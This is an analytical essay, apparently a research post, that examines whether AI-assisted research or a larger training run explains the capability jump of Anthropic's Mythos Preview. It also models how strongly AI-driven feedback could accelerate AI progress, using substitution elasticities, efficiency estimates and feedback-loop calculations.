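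Anthropic had a reason to prefer this conclusion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for when automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the pace. If AI had caused the bend in the index, the company would have had to consider whether it had crossed that threshold. The interviews may still be right, but what counts as "significant" is a matter of judgement. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's engineers were already merging about 2.5 times as much code as before, so AI probably wrote some of the software behind the advances. Researchers might reasonably call that routine help, but it could still have saved them weeks.

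The timing supports Anthropic's narrower point that Mythos Preview couldn't have helped with the work that produced it, so any feedback behind the jump must have come from earlier, weaker models. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions after staff gained access to it. The contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared, and some supposed discoveries were reliable execution of a human's plan. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody reported.

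If Anthropic's attribution is right, it counts against feedback as the cause of the jump. It also counts against the critic's claim that compute is nearly all that matters, because Anthropic credits research and doesn't mention a larger training run. But research and scale may overlap as explanations, because making a training run several times larger takes research, for instance to keep the run stable or to divide the work between more chips. If that was the advance, people worked out how to train a larger model, and Mythos Preview improved because of its size.

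### What smaller Claude models achieved

A smaller Anthropic model from the same time as Mythos Preview would show what the company's methods could do without the extra size. Opus 4.7 comes close to being that model. Anthropic released it on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and conceded that it was weaker, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports.

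Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above Anthropic's earlier trend, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The trend rose by about 0.3 points in the nine days between the two models, so Opus 4.7 scored about 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview. The formula gives the same difference for a doubling of compute. If Anthropic used the same methods for both models, that gap is the effect of size. The remaining 3.9 of the 8.4 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would then be due to better methods, since Opus 4.7 also gained them over Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi similarly concludes that Mythos Preview is above the trend because it can use its extra size.

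The split into roughly equal halves is very uncertain. For two later models with similar scores, Anthropic gives 95% confidence intervals 8 and 9 points wide, about twice the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic may also have used its sensitive advance only in Mythos Preview, in which case the gap partly reflects a difference in methods and overstates the effect of size.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, would bias the result the other way. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on the outputs of Mythos Preview, the size of Mythos Preview raised both scores, and the gap between them understates what size contributed. Without distillation, Opus 4.7 might even have fallen below the old trend.

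Mythos Preview was available to help with the next Opus for longer than the nine days between the two announcements. Staff had an early version from 24 February, about seven weeks before the release of Opus 4.7, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page of notes on the system card. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May, three months after that first access, and was also on the old trend. That is slightly stronger evidence against feedback than Opus 4.7's score, but three months is only half the delay that Burtsev considers plausible.

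The performance of Opus 5, from July 2026, is the hardest to explain by model size. Anthropic scores Opus 5 at 162.1 on its index and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at 161.3, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Opus 5 did better on three of six automated research tests, and Mythos 5 did better on the other three. An Opus model had therefore reached the level of the larger tier within four months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

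The change was even sharper on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Each model made 410 attempts, ten at each of 41 flaws. Opus 4.8 completed 2 attacks, its successor Opus 5 completed 99, and Mythos 5, from the larger tier, completed 132. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was about three times the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so a measure can jump without a move to a larger tier. Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks.

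Still, a tier is a product name and doesn't fix a model's size, so Anthropic could have made Opus 5 larger than Opus 4.8. It could also have distilled Opus 5 from a Mythos model. The larger tier also keeps an advantage in some work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cybersecurity tests. In other work the advantage seems to fade quickly, since Opus 5.5 reportedly does most work as well as Fable 5.1, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5.1, at a lower cost.

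### GPT-4.5 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI had already released a much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-4.5 shows that a larger model doesn't always bring a jump, but it isn't strong evidence that size has little effect. If OpenAI used ten times as much compute as it had for GPT-4, the formula gives a gain of 15 points. But GPT-4 was nearly two years old, and if training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, it should have grown 14- to 22-fold in that time. GPT-4.5 would have been slightly behind the trend in compute despite its size, so there was no reason to expect it to be ahead of the trend in capability.

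It also came out five months after o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Developers make a reasoning model by further training a pretrained model on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the attempts that succeed. This change in method brought the industry-wide jump that Epoch AI found on three of its four metrics, without a matching rise in pretraining compute.

According to Transformer, each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue the pattern, but OpenAI chose not to do a run of that size. Greenblatt guesses the same figure for Mythos Preview. If he is right, Anthropic carried out in 2026 a training run of the size that OpenAI had chosen not to do in 2025.

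Compute still matters for reasoning models, because practice on problems and long answers both require it. But these models separated model size from the total compute behind performance. The critic's argument combines the two, even though a developer with more chips can use them for more practice or longer answers without training a larger model.

### How size and method combine

So far, the calculations have assumed that a better method helps a small model as much as a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the efficiency of pretraining improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of leading models. To show what could follow, they write down an extreme case. Let A stand for the quality of the methods and T for training compute. Effective compute is usually A × T,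 but in the extreme case it is:

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

A better method is then useless until the developer has enough compute to exploit it. Suppose A and T both start at 2, and the developer doubles one or both of them:

| Change | Effective compute | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Better methods only | 4 | 0 |
| More compute only | 8 | 4.5 |
| Both | 16 | 9.0 |

The two changes together add 9 points, but each one's share depends on the order. If compute doubles first, compute and methods each add 4.5 points. If the methods improve first, they add nothing, and the later increase in compute seems to add all 9. Research progress could accumulate this way for months without raising any score, until a larger training run made all the gains appear at once. Outsiders would credit the hardware, while the researchers would credit their own work.

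Real methods surely depend less on scale than this. Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 without moving to the larger tier, and the first reasoning models improved without a matching increase in pretraining. But even a weaker dependence on scale would help explain how a larger model and human research could both have been necessary for Mythos Preview.

My best guess is that the larger size accounts for about half of the gain over Opus 4.6 and better methods for the other half, though part of each contribution depends on the other. The main evidence is the comparison with Opus 4.7, but its error bars are so wide that size could explain almost none of the gain or nearly all of it. Size is a poorer explanation for what came afterwards. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the quicker progress since October 2025, although one large increase in compute followed by little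 growth could still average out to an ordinary year's growth.

The critic therefore seems to be partly right about the cause. Size probably mattered, but it probably wasn't nearly the only cause, and the outside-jump reading doesn't require it to be. If people made the advances without much help from AI, as Anthropic maintains, the jump had an outside cause whether it came from more chips or better ideas. Anthropic could narrow the question considerably by publishing the ratio of Mythos Preview's training compute to that of Opus 4.6. If the ratio were 2, methods would have to explain about half of the gain, whereas a ratio of 4 could explain all of it.

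## Whether AI-written code can bring more computing power

If extra training compute produced even half of the gain at Mythos Preview, it matters where that compute came from. The critic of Anthropic's essay argues that it came from outside the self-reinforcing loop. Chip makers plan new factories years ahead, and a data centre can't open until builders finish it and the grid can supply its power. Faster coding changes neither schedule. However, research might substitute for extra chips, and revenue from better models might eventually pay for more of them.

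### Complements and substitutes

Suppose an AI company has ten researchers and enough compute for ten experiments a week. If every result takes one researcher and one experiment, hiring ten more researchers adds nothing, because they have no experiments to run. Researchers and compute are then perfect complements. If a researcher could instead get the same result from a week of analysis without an experiment, the new researchers would produce ten more results a week. Researchers and compute would be perfect substitutes.

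The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. It ranges from 0 for perfect complements to infinity for perfect substitutes. The table shows how much research output grows if labour increases while compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
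| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 |

If labour doubles, the value of σ makes little difference to output unless it is close to 0, but if labour increases a thousandfold, the difference is very large. As labour grows, output approaches a limit if σ is below 1 and grows without limit if σ is 1 or above. At σ = 0.5, the limit is twice the original output.

### Efficiency gains in place of chips

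A reader replied to the critic that research could still replace compute even if compute is the whole reason Mythos Preview beats the Opus models, because halving the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The reader estimated that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, at least twice the growth in training compute.

Other estimates range from almost nothing to 60-fold. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects four of them. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* adds a low one, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest.

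| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining methods that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | Tadepalli |
| Pretraining with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | Gundlach |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5× | Tadepalli |
| Pretraining language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | Tadepalli |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× | Tadepalli |
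| All stages of training | 3.5× or 10× | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Matching a capability level that others have already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | MIRI |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. For example, an estimate for all stages of training should be higher than one for pretraining alone. Even when estimates agree, it may be partly by luck. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all put progress at 3- to 4-fold a year. One covers training compute, one covers the cost of running open models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

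MIRI, an AI safety organisation, looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute. A follower can copy known methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, so it can reach an old level with far less compute than the leading company needs to reach a new one. The critic's argument depends on the leader's progress, and the 60-fold figure is weak evidence about that.

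A more serious problem is that much of the past gain in efficiency depended on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time and measured the effect. At small scale, those innovations accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and other innovations from the literature for less than another tenfold. Much of the remaining gap came from methods that save more compute in larger training runs. In their accounting of a 6,930-fold gain, as Tadepalli reports it, 2,700-fold depends on scale. That leaves only about 2.6-fold over 11 years, or the 1.09-fold a year shown in the table.

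This supports the critic, because if most methods help only as training runs grow, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't count on the historical rate of improvement. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With fixed chips, they would have had a reason to look for other savings, though nobody knows how many they would have found.

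The critic's stronger claim, that training compute is nearly all that matters, doesn't fit these figures well. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, better methods account for 24% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) if they raise efficiency 1.6-fold a year, 42% if they raise it 3-fold and 60% if they raise it 10-fold. Tadepalli uses a separate estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon. The time horizon would then grow 1.46 times as fast if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and hardware growth stayed the same.

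### Experiments use chips too

Finding these efficiency gains takes a lot of compute, as the reader conceded it might. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about 10% of that on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI spread some of the costs over. Still, the results look similar for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before selling shares. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 12% of research and development compute for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax.

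These shares show that companies find experiments worth paying for, but researchers might manage with fewer. They can choose experiments more carefully, or test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, researchers can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. But the findings of Gundlach and colleagues imply that a small test can miss a method that helps only at large scale.

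Better software can also get more experiments out of the same chips. Denain and Wu point out that chips do less useful work during research than during a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose experiments use 20% of the chips' capacity, and Claude's debugging and faster code raise that to 30%. The company then has 50% more compute for experiments. This is the most literal way AI-written code can bring more computing power, but the gains can't continue for long, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and in practice stays well below that.

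Coding agents also use chips that could run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so it could still be small or could now be large. Either way, a company that runs more agents on a fixed stock of chips has less compute left to test what they produce.

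### An attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace staff with compute should have responded by using much more compute per employee. In their main equation, σ is the strength of that response:

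$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The estimate for σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58. This means that if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 2.6% more of it per employee, so the two are good substitutes.

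Whitfill and Wu then tried another model, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. If research compute and the size of training runs both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. In this model, the price of an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each operation has become cheaper. The model gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements.

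So the same data support both nearly unlimited gains from extra research labour and almost none. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to fill many gaps. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the error would change only the constant in the equation, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates.

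The assumption weakens the second model's estimate the most. It fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The model also controls for training compute, which by assumption moves in step with research compute. That leaves only staff numbers to respond to prices, so an estimate near 0 may mean only that hiring didn't follow relative prices.

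The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where output has a ceiling. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could also be slightly above 1.

### From a fourfold uplift to faster progress

The degree of substitution determines how much AI progress speeds up when researchers get more done. The best-known measure of how much more they get done is Anthropic's March 2026 poll, in which the average answer was about fourfold, but it is rough. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes it as an informal poll on the company's Slack with 130 self-selected respondents, who picked from a list of multiples instead of giving their own figures. The question included an example of 1.25-fold, which may have lowered the answers,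 but enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the average.

Anthropic also doubts that people can answer such a question quickly when their work has changed. Suppose an engineer used to split a 40-hour week equally between coding and planning, and Claude makes her coding ten times as fast. Her old week's work now takes 22 hours, an uplift of 1.8. If she moves to 30 hours of coding and 10 of planning, she does work that would have taken 310 hours before, an apparent uplift of nearly 8. But most of the extra code is work she would never have done by hand, so it is probably worth less.

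Other evidence supports a substantial uplift but doesn't confirm its size. Cunningham and colleagues note that technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a measure that doesn't rely on self-reports, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code. That share rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. It covers only exceptional days, so the fourfold rise doesn't mean that total output rose fourfold.

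To convert uplift into progress, suppose that progress is proportional to research labour raised to a power a, with compute fixed. An uplift of u then multiplies the pace of progress by:

$$u^{a}$$

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two expert views of this conversion. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold uplift would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies that a is about 0.4. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed uplift is fourfold, doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold uplift, which implies that a is about 0.19. A fourfold uplift would then make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

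The article treats these views as contradictory, but they conflict only if a stays the same at every level of uplift. If compute and labour are complements, each further increase in labour helps less. Take σ = 0.4, with an initial weight of 65% on labour:

$$\text{speed-up} = \left(0.35 + 0.65\,u^{-1.5}\right)^{-2/3}$$

| Uplift | Constant a, from Greenblatt's estimate | Constant a, from Anthropic's statement | Complements, σ = 0.4 |
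|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4× | 1.75 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 10× | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 40× | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With these values, Greenblatt is right about a fourfold uplift and Anthropic is right about a fortyfold one. I chose the values to fit both claims, so the match isn't evidence that the values are correct. But it shows that people could agree about the present and still make very different forecasts. At an uplift of 40, progress could be twice as fast or more than four times as fast.

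Spending gives an independent estimate of a. A company that spends efficiently will keep hiring until an extra dollar spent on staff adds as much research as an extra dollar spent on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in this case, labour's share of spending equals a for small changes. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. At a = ⅓, a fourfold uplift gives a speed-up of 1.6. If σ is 0.4 instead, the same starting share gives a speed-up of only 1.3.

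*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour's share in research and development across the whole economy at around 70%. At that share, a fourfold uplift would give a speed-up of 2.6. But most research uses far less compute than AI research does, so the figure for AI research is the better guide. The plausible range is therefore about 1.3 to 1.6, below Greenblatt's estimate. If the true uplift were 2.5, Kwa's central guess, the speed-up at a = ⅓ would fall to about 1.4.

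These multiples compare the present with a company that uses no AI, but progress in 2025 already included some help from AI. If earlier models had doubled researchers' output and Mythos Preview raised it to four times the original, the new model only doubled it. Progress would then be about 1.3 times as fast as before on Greenblatt's conversion and 1.1 times on Anthropic's. Even if the poll is accurate, this channel alone probably didn't double the pace of progress within a few months.

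An AI company could settle much of this by randomly giving some teams more research labour and others more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The questions would need to cover large increases as well as small ones, because the table's columns differ most for large ones.

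### Better models and the money for chips

A better model can also attract customers and investors, whose money the company can spend on more chips. This loop works even if the company's own engineers never use AI, so none of the charts in Anthropic's essay measures it.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These estimates include the cost of serving customers, so only part of the money buys compute for research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

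Demand accounts for at least some of the growth in compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic secured more compute because demand for its models was rising rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue across AI companies grows about threefold a year, with Anthropic an outlier. But they add that investors, not customers, provide most of the companies' budgets. In 2024, OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and spent around $6 billion on compute alone. Investors can pay for chips before a model earns anything, which shortens the loop. But this also means that spending can rise because of hopes for future models rather than what current ones can do.

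How long the loop takes depends on where the chips come from. The quickest way to get more is to rent capacity in existing data centres, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, for example. Training a model then takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If customers take three months to respond to a better model, and the company takes another three to find and set up the chips, the next model arrives about nine months after the first. If the company has to wait 18 months for a new data centre instead, the loop takes two years. Forethought expects better chip designs to take many months to reach data centres, and new chip factories to take years.

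Renting gives one company more compute without adding any to the world's supply. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. Once they can't take any more, the world would have to build data centres faster, and capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. More spending doesn't always get data centres built, either. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

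It is reasonable, then, to assume that a new model does not affect a single company's physical compute for the first six to nine months after it arrives, or the industry's for perhaps one to two years. Anthropic's charts end about four months after its staff first got Mythos Preview, so the critic is right about chips over that period. But effective compute can grow within months, because researchers can find a better method and use it in the next training run.

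Over several years, chips were part of the self-reinforcing loop even for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could afford a large training run partly because earlier Claude models had attracted customers and investors. By 2027, Anthropic will have had time to train new models on the compute it bought in late 2026. If those models improve faster than the old trend, part of the reason may be the money that Mythos Preview and its successors brought in, even if the code they wrote made little difference.

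## How strong the measured feedback is

Better models can pay for more chips and help researchers find better methods, but both effects could be real and still be too weak to make progress self-reinforcing. A capability curve isn't enough to determine their strength. In Burtsev's model, outside inputs can produce fast growth, and feedback can become self-amplifying long before growth visibly speeds up. Anthropic writes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in its January 2026 report *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

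An analyst therefore has to measure the feedback directly, by estimating how much faster the next improvements arrive when the current model gets slightly better and nothing else changes. Cunningham and colleagues break this effect into links that AI companies could measure one at a time.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose a company makes its training methods 1% more efficient. The gain then passes through three links:

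1. The next model is more capable. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by c hundredths of a point.
2. The better model adds to research effort, which combines the work of staff, AI agents and experiments. Each ECI point raises research effort by a fraction h.
3. The extra effort speeds up discovery. Each 1% of extra effort raises the pace of discovery by q%.

Through these links, the pace of discovery rises by q × h × c per cent. Higher efficiency also changes the pace directly, by s per cent. The value of s is large if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and small or negative if researchers have used up the easy ideas.

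Efficiency is now 1% higher, so discovery also has to be 1% faster just to keep the same percentage growth. Growth speeds up without any extra staff or chips if:

$$s + qhc > 1$$

Without AI, only s remains. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put it well below 1, so steady progress there has required more and more researchers. As long as s is below 1, the condition can also take this form:

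$$\frac{q}{1-s} \times h \times c > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research. Observing q and s separately is hard, but when efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They use 6.5 for c, the same slope that converts training compute into index points. The condition then requires h to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

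One more ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the capability index, and staff polled by Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift. At an even rate of growth, the uplift rises 9% per point (4^(1/16)). A 1% gain in efficiency would add 0.065 points to the index, which would raise research effort by about 0.6%. The feedback is therefore about 0.6 of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

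### Feedback below the threshold

If staff and chips stopped growing, feedback of 0.6 would let progress slow down. But they haven't stopped growing, and weak feedback still multiplies the effect of that growth. Let G be the product of the three factors. Every unit of growth from outside returns as G units, then G² units, and so on. If the factors stay constant, effective compute eventually grows faster than it would without feedback by a factor of:

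$$1 + G + G^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-G}$$

| Rise in research productivity per ECI point | G | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.29 | 1.4× |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4× |
| 13.5% | 0.88 | 8× |
| More than about 15% | Above 1 | Keeps rising |

If the true figure is anywhere from 4.5% to 13.5% instead of 9%, G stays below 1, but the eventual pace ranges from 1.4 to 8 times what it would be without feedback.

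METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If AI caused all of that acceleration and its full effect has already shown up, G is only about 0.5. So AI could have nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic without making progress self-sustaining. In that case, the faster pace would hold steady as long as staff and compute kept growing as before.

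### How far the inputs could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for h, the response of research effort to capability. The poll is a weak substitute. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and cited its own work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, and recommended a larger sample and finer response options.

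Kwa estimates the uplift from merged code instead. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and code output rises 8-fold, the simplest formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, his estimate is 2.3 to 2.7. Replacing the fourfold uplift with 2.3 to 2.8 lowers G to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The calculation also combines one model's uplift with another model's score. Staff reported the fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview, but the 16-point difference is measured to Opus 4.8, which scores about 3.5 points lower on Anthropic's index. Measured to Mythos Preview instead, the difference is 19.5 points, so a fourfold uplift is 7% per point and G is about 0.5.

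A larger problem is that the poll was about people's productivity, while h describes all research effort, including experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on total research output tends to be smaller. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises the total only 1.6-fold, and G falls to about 0.2.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate h without surveys. If a company spends efficiently, h equals the share of its research spending that goes to running AI agents, multiplied by a number, γ, that compares the value of better agents with that of more agents. Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one ECI point is worth as much as running roughly 16% to 35% more agents. For h to reach 0.15, agents would need to make up at least half of all research spending. No company has published that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think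 it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If it were 10%, G would be only 0.1 to 0.2. This calculation counts the agents' own work but may miss some of the help they give to staff.

The estimate of G is higher if efficiency grows faster. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and one estimate for the whole training process is tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is then 2.1 and G is about 1.2, even with the same 9%. But the return is lower if research effort has more than tripled. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so effort there may have grown much faster than it did when researchers estimated efficiency growth.

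The value of 6.5 for the factor c may be too high because it is based on the assumption that better methods raise capability as much as extra compute does. If some methods help only in larger training runs, a company with fixed compute would get less from them.

Finally, the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect h to rise with capability, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%, well above the threshold.

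| Change to the published estimate | G |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Uplift of 2.3 to 2.8, from merged code | 0.3–0.4 |
| Mythos Preview's score instead of that of Opus 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 0.2 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| All of the uplift came in the last 8 points | 1.2 |

The code data give a rough check on the last row. By Kwa's simplest formula, uplift rose from 1.6 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.8 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's index rose by about 11 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so uplift grew about 5.5% per point, which is also roughly the average since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This measure doesn't show a recent rise in h, but quarterly data and a handful of models can't rule one out.

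The evidence therefore favours a value below 1 for the period up to mid-2026, mainly because most corrections to the estimated fourfold uplift lower that estimate. The evidence is much weaker for the present. In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also covers only better methods. Any feedback through revenue and chips would add to the estimate, as would feedback between companies, which Burtsev adds to his model. Suppose each of two companies has feedback of 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because each would have total feedback of 1.1. Companies copy one another's published methods and hire one another's staff, so an estimate for a single company may miss some of the feedback.

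Self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow, because the loop only needs AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could become far better at tasks with checkable answers while the broader skills that matter to the economy improve more slowly. An index made up mostly of coding and maths tests might then show strong acceleration that people in other kinds of work would hardly notice.

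### Agents that find only the easy gains

The calibration assumes that a better model keeps adding to research effort. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe agents whose contribution runs out. They compare research to picking apples. A person can reach the whole tree, while a robot picks faster but reaches only the lower branches. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is:

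$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here x is the amount spent on humans (H) or agents (A), and r is how quickly each finds apples. Only humans reduce the second term.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to a training method, and agents can find 40 of them. Each week, agents working alone find half of those they can find but haven't yet, while humans working alone find 5% of all the improvements that remain.

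| Improvements left after | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 80 | 70 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Humans alone | 95 | 90 | 81 | 59.9 |

The agents are far ahead at first, but humans overtake them in the tenth week, and the agents never get below 60. A company does best to use agents until an extra dollar spent on humans brings the same return, and then switch to humans. From then on, humans still find 5% of the remaining improvements each week, so the agents have raised efficiency without changing the rate of progress.

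The critic of Anthropic's essay attributes this pattern to a larger model, but here AI-assisted research causes it. The mechanism resembles the growth spurts that occur when AI can improve only one part of training. Each new model would find improvements that were slightly too hard for the previous one, which would bring another burst of progress.

Overall progress could still look smooth because, as Cunningham and Shetty point out, new models arrive often, each human discovery creates new openings for agents, and AI also helps humans with their own research. The bursts become self-sustaining if each generation improves the next by more than the last one did. In terms of METR's time horizon, each doubling would have to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

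Their evidence from real projects fits the model fairly well. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new optimiser called Muon, cut the time by 21%, while two improvements made with AI cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to another small training program over two days. It found about 20 useful changes that together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking.

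Agents can also improve large systems. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important part of Gemini's training 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. These gains are valuable, but Google can't repeat the scheduling gain by recovering the same idle capacity again.

The model also explains why an agent can improve unoptimised code much more than code that other agents have already worked on. This is another reason to expect much less than Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's real training code, which skilled engineers and earlier Claude models had already worked on.

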